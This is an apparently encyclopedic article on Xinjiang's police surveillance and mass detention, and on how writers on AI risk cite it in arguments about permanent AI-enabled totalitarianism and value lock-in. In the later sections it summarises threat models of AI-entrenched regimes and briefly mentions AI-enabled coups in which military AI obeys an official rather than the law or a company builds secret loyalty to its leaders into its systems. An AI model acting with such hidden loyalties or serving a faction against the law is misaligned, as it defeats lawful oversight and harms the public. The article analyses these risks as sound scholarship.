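# Xinjiang surveillance as an example in debates on AI-enabled totalitarianism and lock-in

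## The policing of Xinjiang and the idea of permanent totalitarian rule

Xinjiang is a region in the far west of China and the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Since about 2017, its police have combined cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and a central data system with the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the region as a present-day case of AI-assisted repression. Some treat it as an early form of a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Whether the example supports this view depends partly on the facts of the crackdown and partly on what would make a regime permanent.

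### From the 2009 riots to the camps

Xinjiang is formally an "autonomous region", the equivalent of a province, and covers a sixth of China's territory. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, puts its population at 25.85 million. It reports that the Uyghur share fell from more than 75 per cent in 1953 to about 45 per cent now, while the share of Han Chinese, the country's majority group, rose from 7 per cent to about 42. The office attributes most of the change to Han migration, which government incentives encouraged.

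In July 2009 riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital. Further attacks, some of them in cities outside Xinjiang, killed scores of people. In 2014 attackers drove two cars through a street market in Urumqi while setting off explosives, killing nearly 40 bystanders. Darren Byler, a scholar of surveillance, told the German broadcaster DW that the state presented this attack as a kind of Chinese 9/11 and that it gave the impetus for high-tech surveillance (Li, 2025, *Xi celebrates in Xinjiang amid surveillance and repression*).

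The government launched its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in May 2014. Chinese law bans terrorism and extremism, and defines them so broadly that the ban can cover "abnormal" beards and baby names that show too much religious fervour. Repression rose sharply again after 29 August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, until then the Communist Party's chief in Tibet, took the same post in Xinjiang.

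Much of what foreign readers know about the policing that followed comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch. Chen brought the "convenience police station", a small street-corner post, from Tibet, and officials built a dense network of them. They also divided neighbourhoods into a grid to watch residents more closely. Machines at some checkpoints recognised people by face or identity card and copied identifying data from their phones. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and took voice samples from those who applied for passports. Party or state officials visited households, stayed in some, and entered what they learned into apps.

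Mass detention began in earnest in the spring of 2017. In *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*, Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020) use "preventive repression" to mean repression intended to stop opposition from forming rather than to punish it afterwards. The best-known part of the campaign was a system of political indoctrination camps, to which neighbourhood and village committees could send people without going through the courts. Meanwhile, police and courts rushed a comparable number of people through criminal cases and into ordinary prisons.

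Estimates at the time put up to a million people in the camps, and Greitens and her co-authors allowed for as many as 1.5 million. In *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, Grose traces one widely used figure to leaked police documents that recorded 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in spring 2018. From these the researcher Adrian Zenz calculated a detention rate of 12.3 per cent in counties where non-Han groups were the majority. He then applied a more cautious rate of 10 per cent to the region's whole minority population, which gave a total of about a million. According to Grose, this total includes people in pre-trial detention and prison as well as camps, so the calculation does not support claims that the camps alone held a million people. Grose considers the estimate plausible but unverifiable.

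### Beijing's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government describes all this as counterterrorism. In a 2019 white paper quoted by OHCHR, it says the authorities had destroyed 1,588 terrorist gangs and arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014. Officials also say the region has had no terrorist incidents since 2016. They call the camps "vocational education and training centres" for people who had committed minor offences, and in 2019 the region's chairman said that all the trainees had graduated.

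Part of this account is well founded. The attacks happened and killed many people, and Greitens and her co-authors think that party leaders did fear militants returning from abroad. But the government's own figures suggest a much wider target. The same white paper reports that 30,645 people were punished for "illegal religious activities", more than twice the number arrested as terrorists. The claim that the camps trained minor offenders is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because the authorities sent some people there after they had served prison sentences. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) reproduces a police report from Urumqi about a man who finished a prison sentence on 28 February 2019. Officers collected him from the detention centre and took him to a "vocational education centre" for "transformation through education". The database, which documents individual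 detainees, has 50 cases of people sent to camps on their release from prison or very soon after.

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. Its staff studied laws, statistics, court decisions and satellite images, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region since 2016. They also used leaked police files, several of which they judged highly likely to be authentic, but never as the only source for a finding. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* (2022) quotes the office's conclusion that the treatment of Uyghurs and other minorities "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China's UN mission replied that the report was based on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to South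 China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

The UN office said only "may", but the US State Department and several parliaments, including those of Canada, France and the UK, have gone further and recognised the situation as genocide, crimes against humanity or both, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect.

### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

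Most researchers think the camp system wound down in 2019, though Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) says only that some camps "appear to have closed". The prisons stayed full. Prosecutors charged more than 578,000 people in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022, according to the Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026), which took the figure from a Uyghur rights group's compilation of official data. The Xinjiang Victims Database estimates that around half a million people received prison terms in the mass sentencing that began in 2017. The average term is nearly ten years, and the first large groups were not due for release until 2022. Grose cites a 2025 estimate that about 459,000 of those prosecuted between 2017 and 2022 were still in custody.

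The surveillance has become harder to see. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that many checkpoints and police stations had already gone. Byler told DW in September 2025 that checkpoints were less intrusive, but that the authorities were still using facial recognition and licence-plate recognition and tracking people's digital behaviour. The American radio station WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026) reports that the monitoring systems have grown. If that is right, the state has kept the automated surveillance while reducing the part that needs officers on the street, which would matter a good deal for arguments about AI. The evidence is weaker than it was for 2017 to 2019, though. Grose told DW that researchers have lost virtually all access to the region, and the tourists who now visit in large numbers mostly don't know enough about the earlier conditions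 to make a comparison.

The policy does not look temporary either. On a visit in September 2025, President Xi Jinping called for "every possible effort to uphold social stability". In March 2026 the national legislature adopted an "Ethnic Unity Law", which Human Rights Watch said wrote existing policies against minority rights into statute. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed concern about the law in June 2026. Foreign pressure has meanwhile faded. In ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026), two Uyghur rights advocates observe that governments that once spoke plainly about the region now say little or nothing.

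### The data platform and the American sanctions

The main link between this history and AI is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system that gathers information on Xinjiang's residents and sends officers lists of people to investigate. The Public Security Bureau, the region's police authority, manages it, and a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, supplies it. The platform takes in data from cameras, some with facial recognition, from devices that detect nearby phones and computers, from checkpoints, and from forms that officials fill in on their phones. Some of the people it flags end up in detention. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app that officers carry but described the central system as largely a black box, so claims about how much AI goes into choosing the names need evidence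 beyond the platform's reputation.

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese bodies to its Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. The stated reason in the rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), was that they were implicated in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Muslim minorities. Twenty were state bodies: the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 local police bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were the companies Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Xiamen Meiya Pico, Yitu and Yixin. The rule set a presumption that officials would refuse licences for most goods and software.

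Several of the eight were among the best-known AI companies in China. Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu were known for facial recognition and iFlytek for speech recognition, while Hikvision and Dahua made surveillance cameras. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), described the group as including specialists in artificial intelligence. The US government had linked leading AI developers and a regional police force to the same campaign of abuse, and from then on arguments about selling American technology to those developers also concerned Xinjiang.

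The decision is weaker evidence about AI than its place in the debate suggests. The rule accuses the eight companies of "enabling" abuses but does not describe any product or how the police used it. CETC, whose subsidiary supplies the IJOP, is not among the 28.

### What would make a regime permanent

The other half of the argument comes from a small literature on the very long-run future. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines totalitarianism as a form of autocracy marked by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or for ever. The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" was an early and influential treatment of the idea. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan is particularly worried that fear of other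 catastrophes, such as pandemics or dangerous AI, could lead governments to adopt measures, including widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement might later take over.

Two philosophers associated with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, have since placed the idea within broader concepts. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a future in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible condition. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe, like human extinction, because in both cases humanity loses nearly everything the future might have held. William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to lock-in, in which a set of institutions or values becomes practically impossible to change. MacAskill is particularly concerned with value lock-in,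 the persistence of the values that guide a society.

A government can survive while its values and policies change, and China is an example. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone found outside the place where they were registered to live. Most such controls fell out of use after the economic reforms of 1979, but the authorities in Xinjiang later brought back something close to them. A party's long hold on power is therefore poor evidence of value lock-in. Conversely, values could become fixed in a society that no single dictator or party controls.

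No totalitarian regime has come near permanence so far. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have brought such regimes down, alone or in combination:

- **Outside competition.** Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.
- **Internal resistance.** Rival political groups or popular movements can weaken the leaders from within.
- **Succession.** A regime may soften or collapse once a particularly oppressive leader dies or steps down. The Soviet Union broke up a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

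North Korea's Kim family has held out against all three for more than 75 years, but even that is short compared with the periods these writers have in mind.

The argument is that advanced AI could counter each of these forces. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer or coerce them. It might use surveillance and lie detection to find resistance movements before they could threaten it. And a ruler might direct an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death, with error-correcting techniques to keep those goals from drifting. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a chance below 1 per cent that such a regime will arise, come to dominate the world or a large part of it, and then entrench itself. It also points out that new technology could help a resistance movement share information.

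Xinjiang is most relevant to the question of internal resistance, since the declared purpose of the campaign was to deal with threats before they materialised. But it is one region of a state that still has powerful foreign rivals and an ageing leader, and the intensive policing there is only about ten years old. It is therefore unclear how much Xinjiang can teach us about a regime that could last forever.

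## How writers on AI risk use Xinjiang in their arguments

Writers on AI risk use Xinjiang to support different claims. Some cite it only to show that a state is already misusing AI. Others treat it as the trial run of a system that could spread across China and abroad, and a few extend the argument to a regime that would never end. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and writers often move from one to the next within a few sentences.

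### Misuse that is already happening

The modest claim was being made by January 2019, when the Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American foreign-policy think tank, published a commentary contrasting AI that analyses MRI scans for cancer with AI that helps authoritarian governments watch their citizens. The commentary gave Xinjiang and Tibet as examples of the second. Almost any real use of AI by the police is enough to make such a claim true, and the police in Xinjiang did use facial recognition. But a reader can accept the claim and still believe that the camps would have been just as full without AI.

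Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, builds more on the example in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It is mainly about what he calls "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. His central premise about repression is that autocrats today need humans to follow their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those humans are willing to be. An autocracy that relied on AI would not face this limit. It could use swarms of armed drones, propaganda tailored to each person, and surveillance good enough to list everyone who disagrees with the government. Amodei says that surveillance on this scale does not exist today, even in China.

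Amodei then ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He thinks the party has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which has used AI in the repression of Uyghurs. He concludes that nobody should sell the party chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

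The Uyghurs appear in this argument only in a parenthesis, as evidence that China's leaders would be willing to use powerful AI for repression. That is a reasonable inference from how they have used existing tools, and it would hold even if the AI in Xinjiang turned out to be crude. The rest of the argument depends on Amodei's forecast of what AI will soon be able to do, which the history of Xinjiang cannot confirm.

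### A prototype for other places

In *The Panopticon Is Already Here*, an essay in The Atlantic, the journalist Ross Andersen (2020) imagined a system that would combine data on every citizen to predict political resistance. He wrote that Xinjiang already had "a crude version" of it. Once Xi Jinping had perfected the system there, Andersen argued, no technological limit would stop him from extending it across China. Xi could also export it and so entrench "a whole generation of autocrats".

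There was some evidence that Xinjiang's surveillance technology was spreading within China and abroad. CETC, the state contractor that built much of the region's surveillance system, boasted of pilot projects in Zhejiang, Guangdong and Shenzhen and called them groundwork for a national rollout. The Carnegie Endowment cited reports that CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up that also supplied police forces in Xinjiang, had signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government in April 2018. CloudWalk was to provide facial recognition for the security services and build a national image database.

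A deal like Zimbabwe's shows that a supplier found a new customer, but not that the customer gets a system like Xinjiang's. That system also includes checkpoints, home visits and camps, which Zimbabwe would have to provide itself.

Andersen acknowledged that in 2020 systems of the scope he described were "still in development". Most personal data was not combined even within individual companies, and turf wars between agencies had helped to prevent a single government database. In 2018 an AI-powered camera had mistaken a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. ChinaFile reached a similar view after analysing some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found that coordination of surveillance across the country was "partial at best" and its effectiveness uncertain, although officials were working to improve it.

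Andersen's evidence also weakens his argument that AI lets Xi build an oppressive apparatus without the manpower that Mao needed. He reports that the government moved thousands of Han "big brothers and sisters" into homes in Xinjiang to watch over Uyghurs' assimilation. If the campaign needed that many people, anyone who wanted to copy it would need a similar number as well as the software.

### From repression to permanence

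Some of the same writers also describe lasting repression. Andersen warned that a China-led bloc with AI could keep billions of people "from ever securing any measure of political freedom". Amodei writes of a totalitarian state that people cannot escape. *Data Leviathan*, in the New York Review of Books, describes "a new totalitarianism" emerging in Xinjiang, based on collecting and analysing data rather than on state ownership of the economy.

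But a totalitarian regime is not necessarily a permanent one. To get from one to the other, the argument needs four premises, which the longtermist literature supplies between its various authors:

1. AI lets a regime find dissent before it can organise.
2. AI replaces the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders.
3. AI continues to pursue a ruler's aims after the ruler's death.
4. No outside rival is left that could bring the regime down.

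The first premise is the closest to the preventive aim of the Xinjiang campaign. Stephen Clare also relies on it in his 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours. It holds only if the technology is accurate as well as widespread. A state that detains about a tenth of a minority population, the rate Zenz assumed, hardly needs to know who its opponents are. The absence of open resistance since 2017 is weak evidence that software identified the dissenters, because mass detention could have had the same effect. Evidence of how the police chose their targets would be more informative.

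The second premise is Amodei's point about enforcers. Clare applies it to armies, arguing that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust and that autonomous weapons would undermine such resistance. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, extends the point to the economy, arguing that if machines do all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings stop working because people have no labour to withhold or force to threaten. Xinjiang could support this premise if machines there took over work that officials used to do. It could not show the extreme case, in which a regime needs hardly anyone, because the campaign employed large numbers of police, camp staff and visiting officials.

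Xinjiang has no bearing on the third premise. Rulers have long tried to escape death. Clare takes several examples from MacAskill's book, including Chinese emperors who experimented with elixirs of immortality and Kim Il-Sung of North Korea, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans. With AI, only the ruler's goals would need to survive. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the technical case that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of many kinds of values perfectly. The paper argues that AGI would also make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

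Besides using error correction, a dictator could have the AI copied many times and the copies moved to new hardware as the old wears out. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likens an AGI-enforced constitution to one whose interpreters could call up the ghosts of the American founders Madison and Hamilton and treat their answers as decisive. Nothing in Xinjiang tests whether an AI could carry on a dead ruler's policies. Xi has been in power throughout the campaign, and the police platform there stores information about residents, which is a very different task.

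Bryan Caplan's estimates suggest that the fourth premise matters a great deal. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. Part of the gap is true almost by definition, since a world government could hardly coexist with as many independent countries as there are now. Still, Caplan clearly thinks the danger depends on the loss of rivals, and we cannot learn from a campaign in one region of China whether China's rivals will disappear.

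Even if Xinjiang fully confirmed the first two premises, they would imply only that a regime's own people could not overthrow it. The regime might still lose a war or change after its leader died.

### What the longtermist texts rely on instead

The main longtermist texts make little use of Xinjiang. In the September 2025 version of his profile, Clare never names the region or the Uyghurs. His examples come mostly from the twentieth century.

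Hadshar does not mention them either. Her profile discusses China mainly as the competitor in an invented scenario, in which fear of Chinese AI leads the US government to put all American AI development under one secretive council. She also describes AI-enabled coups, in which, for example, military AI might obey an official rather than the law, or an AI company might build secret loyalty to its leaders into its systems. These are ways of seizing power, which the Chinese Communist Party already has. These writers' interest has partly shifted toward such seizures of power. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but only "sometimes" recommends working on stable totalitarianism.

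In the earlier *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, lists "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He bases the risk on lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital footprints everywhere, and stresses that democracies could slide into totalitarianism too. Finnveden and colleagues start from what AGI would make feasible, as does Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which includes AGI-enforced institutions among the developments in our lifetimes that could have extremely persistent effects.

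The Uyghurs do come up in less formal discussion, though not always as a warning. Althaus, who researches long-term risks from malevolent leaders, mentions them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many longtermists debate. He allows that a lasting autocracy might cause fairly little suffering, and writes that most people in China are probably doing fairly well, leaving aside political prisoners and the Uyghurs.

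Discrediting the Xinjiang example would therefore weaken the longtermist case only a little, but it would do more harm to Andersen's argument, which presents the region as a working prototype.

### How far Xinjiang could move the estimate

Clare's rough estimate of the risk over the next century makes it possible to say how much the example could matter. He multiplies three numbers:

- a 25 per cent chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make permanent entrenchment technically possible
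- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries to use them for this
- a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The product is 0.3125 per cent, which Clare rounds to 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones have been met.

Evidence from Xinjiang bears most directly on the second number, the 25 per cent chance that a leader would try to use the technology if it existed. That estimate looks low. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to the research institute V-Dem, and China, one of the most powerful, has already gone to great lengths to pre-empt opposition, so it would be surprising if no leader tried. The example could also move the first number a little in either direction, since entrenchment depends partly on finding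 dissent and replacing enforcers. The third number depends largely on rivals.

The table shows the effect of some changes. Apart from Clare's own figures in the first row, the inputs are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's figures | 25% × 25% × 5% | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 |
| AI did little in Xinjiang, so entrenchment looks harder | 15% × 25% × 5% | 0.19%, or about 1 in 530 |
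| A leader is twice as likely to try | 25% × 50% × 5% | 0.63%, or 1 in 160 |
| A leader is certain to try | 25% × 100% × 5% | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |
| The technology and the attempt are both certain | 100% × 100% × 5% | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

The Xinjiang example could probably justify doubling the second number at most, which would leave the result well below 1 per cent. Even if the first two numbers were both 100 per cent, the result would not exceed 5 per cent.

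The figures are rough. Althaus quotes the profile as giving odds of about 1 in 30,000, presumably from an earlier version, since 80,000 Hours revised the article after receiving feedback. The two published figures differ by a factor of about 90, more than any change in the table.

Of Clare's routes to stable totalitarianism, Xinjiang most resembles "One country is lost", in which the government of a large country entrenches its rule over its own people indefinitely. Such a government could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. It would need only enough strength to keep its rivals out, not a decisive advantage over them, so Clare's 5 per cent estimate may be too low for this case. Elsewhere in the profile, he suggests that entrenchment within one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

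Althaus also thinks a totalitarian or fanatical regime is much more likely to control part of humanity's future than all of it, and puts the chance at perhaps more than 1 per cent. Clare expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replies that autocracies often cooperate and together account for perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of the world economy. Raising the third number in Clare's calculation from 5 to 20 per cent would give a result of 1.25 per cent.

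### Chip exports and the threat to other countries

An autocracy that entrenches itself only at home is less obviously a threat to other countries. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in the American magazine Current Affairs, makes this objection to Amodei. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that a government worried about its own security should ask whether another country is aggressive. By that test it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 9/11 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It also warns of the "security dilemma", in which one side's defensive measures look like aggression to the other, so that an AI arms race against China could bring about the war it was meant to deter. The article adds that Amodei has a financial interest in making AI sound momentous.

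The objection is right about what Xinjiang can show. Amodei says that chip sales would help the party "build an AI totalitarian state and possibly conquer us militarily". The treatment of the Uyghurs is evidence for the claim about totalitarianism but not for the one about conquest. The campaign has had some reach abroad, since Andersen reports that friendly governments, including Egypt's, have arrested Uyghurs and deported them to China. But those governments chose to cooperate, which is very different from being conquered.

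Amodei also has an argument that does not depend on conquest. He writes that even if several powers had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each regime could repress its own population and would be very hard to overthrow, because the people would have no powerful AI of their own. This argument replaces the fourth premise with a weaker one, that rivals survive but do not intervene. The weaker premise has some historical support, because the regimes that 80,000 Hours lists as falling to foreign armies had all attacked other countries first. A regime that stayed within its borders might be left alone, though it would still have to solve the problem of succession.

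This version of the case for withholding chips rests on the interests of people in China and of people whose governments buy Chinese surveillance technology, rather than on American security. Current Affairs agrees that it would be "disturbing" if the Chinese government used AI to entrench its power further, but disagrees with Amodei about the remedy.

Amodei's case for a chip embargo depends on timing. He believes that China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. An embargo would not undo the surveillance that already exists in Xinjiang, which the police built without powerful AI. A delay also would not permanently prevent entrenchment if a regime can copy or steal the technology later, as Clare supposes. Amodei answers that a coalition of democracies with a clear lead in AI could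 use that lead to contain the autocracies and limit their abuses. Current Affairs argues that building such a coalition would make a world war more likely.

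## What the police software and leaked records show about the AI

Outsiders know about the IJOP because Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officers to it, and because between 2019 and 2022 journalists and researchers published several leaks of police and party files that mention it. These sources give a fairly good picture of the instructions officers received from the platform and what they then did, but show much less about how the platform generated those instructions.

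### How the app works

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a version of the app dated 20 November 2017 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The team had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so it saw the app's forms and menus but not the data they would normally contain. Where it could not rebuild a screen, it read the source code.

Officers use the app to record information about people and to investigate those the platform flags. When recording an encounter, an officer picks the setting from a menu (such as a home visit, the street, or a political education camp) and enters details that range from height and blood type to political affiliation. The platform files these under the person's national identity number, along with the data it collects elsewhere. If something looks irregular, the platform flags the person and sends an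 officer an "investigative mission" with the details of the problem. The officer investigates, chooses an explanation from another menu, and reports whether the person seems suspicious and needs further police investigation.

Unusual electricity use is one trigger. The officer receives the dates and the meter reading, and the menu offers explanations such as renovation work or new appliances. It also has an entry for people who are suspicious because they have "no explanation". Driving someone else's car is another trigger. Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read number plates at the entrance and made drivers swipe their identity cards, so the platform can compare the buyer with the car's registered owner. If they differ, an officer has to find out why.

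The app also has a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. Human Rights Watch printed the full list, which falls roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5 | Unofficial imams; people who went on the Hajj without permission |
| Earlier punishment or police attention | 6 | People who served sentences for the 2009 riots, and their families |
| Foreign ties | 4 | People back from abroad; people who did not tell visiting officials about a passport |
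| Moving or dropping out of sight | 5 | People who suddenly sold everything and left |
| Household | 5 | Abnormal electricity use; more children than the law allows |
| Mismatched identity | 3 | A person whose car, phone or identity card belongs to someone else |
| Links to suspects | 3 | People connected to "those on the run" |
| Habits and skills | 4 | People who gave up smartphones, seldom use the front door, or know welding and how to make explosives |
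| Other | 1 | "Other" |

A computer can detect some of these by comparing two records, such as a mismatch between driver and car. Others depend on somebody's opinion. For example, one of the religious types is a person who collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm".

Officers also have to record whether people use any of 51 "suspicious" network tools. Most are foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and many of the rest are virtual private networks, which can get round internet censorship. The list includes iMessage, which comes with every iPhone.

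Much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b", like the one for borrowed cars. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. But that conclusion was inferred from the app, which only receives the missions. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system, which generates them, used more advanced methods.

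The menus suggest that the platform's data was incomplete. When the platform lost track of an identity card, the possible explanations listed included that the owner was in criminal detention or political education. If an officer had to report this, the platform apparently did not always have a record of whom the state had locked up.

### Face recognition and phone searches

Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, is easier to find at the checkpoints, because modern facial recognition works this way. The IJOP app could check a face against the photo on an identity card, and Human Rights Watch at first reported that it did so with Face++, a Megvii product. Megvii objected that nobody had ever used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code, which was part of the login function,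 did not work, and corrected its report. The app is therefore not evidence that software from Megvii, which is on the Entity List, ran the IJOP.

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes daily use of facial recognition, drawing on a database of some 250 million rows leaked from the Urumqi police. In one week of April 2018, officers in Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of around 30,000 people, scanned 935 faces and searched 2,057 people's phones, but found no suspects. A screenshot from a police phone shows five possible matches for one scanned face, the best rated 95.58 per cent likely to be correct. It also shows an instruction to arrest the person at once if the identification was right. That instruction was already in the file, and the software was used to identify the face.

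The phone searches were even more widespread and needed no AI. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed another part of the same leak, a police list of about 50,000 forbidden files. The list gives a hash for each file, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and identifies it. Police forced Urumqi residents to install an app that looked for files with the same hashes. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people.

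The police used a routine technique to search phones across a large city and found matches on about 1,400 of them, or roughly one in 860. Of the thousand or so different files they found, 57 per cent were common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran, and nearly 9 per cent had violent content.

### From flag to detention

The clearest figures on what happened to people after the platform flagged them come from the China Cables, a set of secret party documents that ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published in 2019. The specialists ICIJ consulted judged the documents authentic, though the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern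 Xinjiang for the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After checking them, the officials sent 15,683 to "education and training", meaning the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% |
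| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% |
| Total in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% |

The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which doesn't match the reported total, so at least one number is wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the overall conclusion.

The 64 per cent figure understates the effect of being flagged. Officials were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508 of the people on the list, some of whom had moved away or could not be found. Without them, the share sent to the camps rises to 83 per cent. Another 2,096 people were put under surveillance. Officials could have cleared at most 419 people, less than 2 per cent of the total, so human review offered little protection, at least that week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* similarly concluded that officials judged almost everyone the system picked out to be worth detaining.

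Local officials still seem to have made a difference. A person on the list in Hotan was more than two and a half times as likely to go to a camp as one in Kizilsu. The platform may have flagged different sorts of people in the two places, or Kizilsu's police may have been more lenient. On 28 May 2017, only weeks earlier, the regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, had berated them for being too soft when they detained people. The speech is among the files that Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, authenticated.

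The bulletins also show some of the platform's methods. *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same party command, lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three times or more with the same identity card. Any database can produce such a list by counting. Bulletin No. 14 describes a slightly more complex method, in which tags had different "harmful weights" and people with several tags were to receive harsher treatment. That sounds like a points system, though the prefectures were still to choose between detention, camp and surveillance.

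Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which names more than 2,000 detainees and gives a reason for each detention. The platform had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries". It had recorded, to the second, the length of four calls she received in March 2017 from a foreign number, which Human Rights Watch rang and found to be her sister's.

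The platform apparently made the first selection of people on the Aksu list, and officials then decided to detain them without prosecutors or courts. But some of the reasons for detention are very unlikely to have come from a sensor. One man was in a camp because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Others were detained for being "generally untrustworthy", or simply for being young. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that after a time every locality had a quota for arrests. To meet it, officers picked up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and "people who are lazy", and accused them of extremism.

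The Urumqi database contains cases in which the police acted against people they did not suspect. In one, the IJOP issued an order to investigate a chat group called "Travelers" because many of its 200 or so members had relatives in detention. According to The Intercept, the only person the police rounded up had never heard of the group, and the police wrote that he behaved well and that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and put him under watch, apparently because of his sister's religious activities five months earlier. People could also end up in the camps without being flagged by the platform. Police officers and neighbours watched residents at patriotic flag-raising ceremonies and recommended some of them for re-education.

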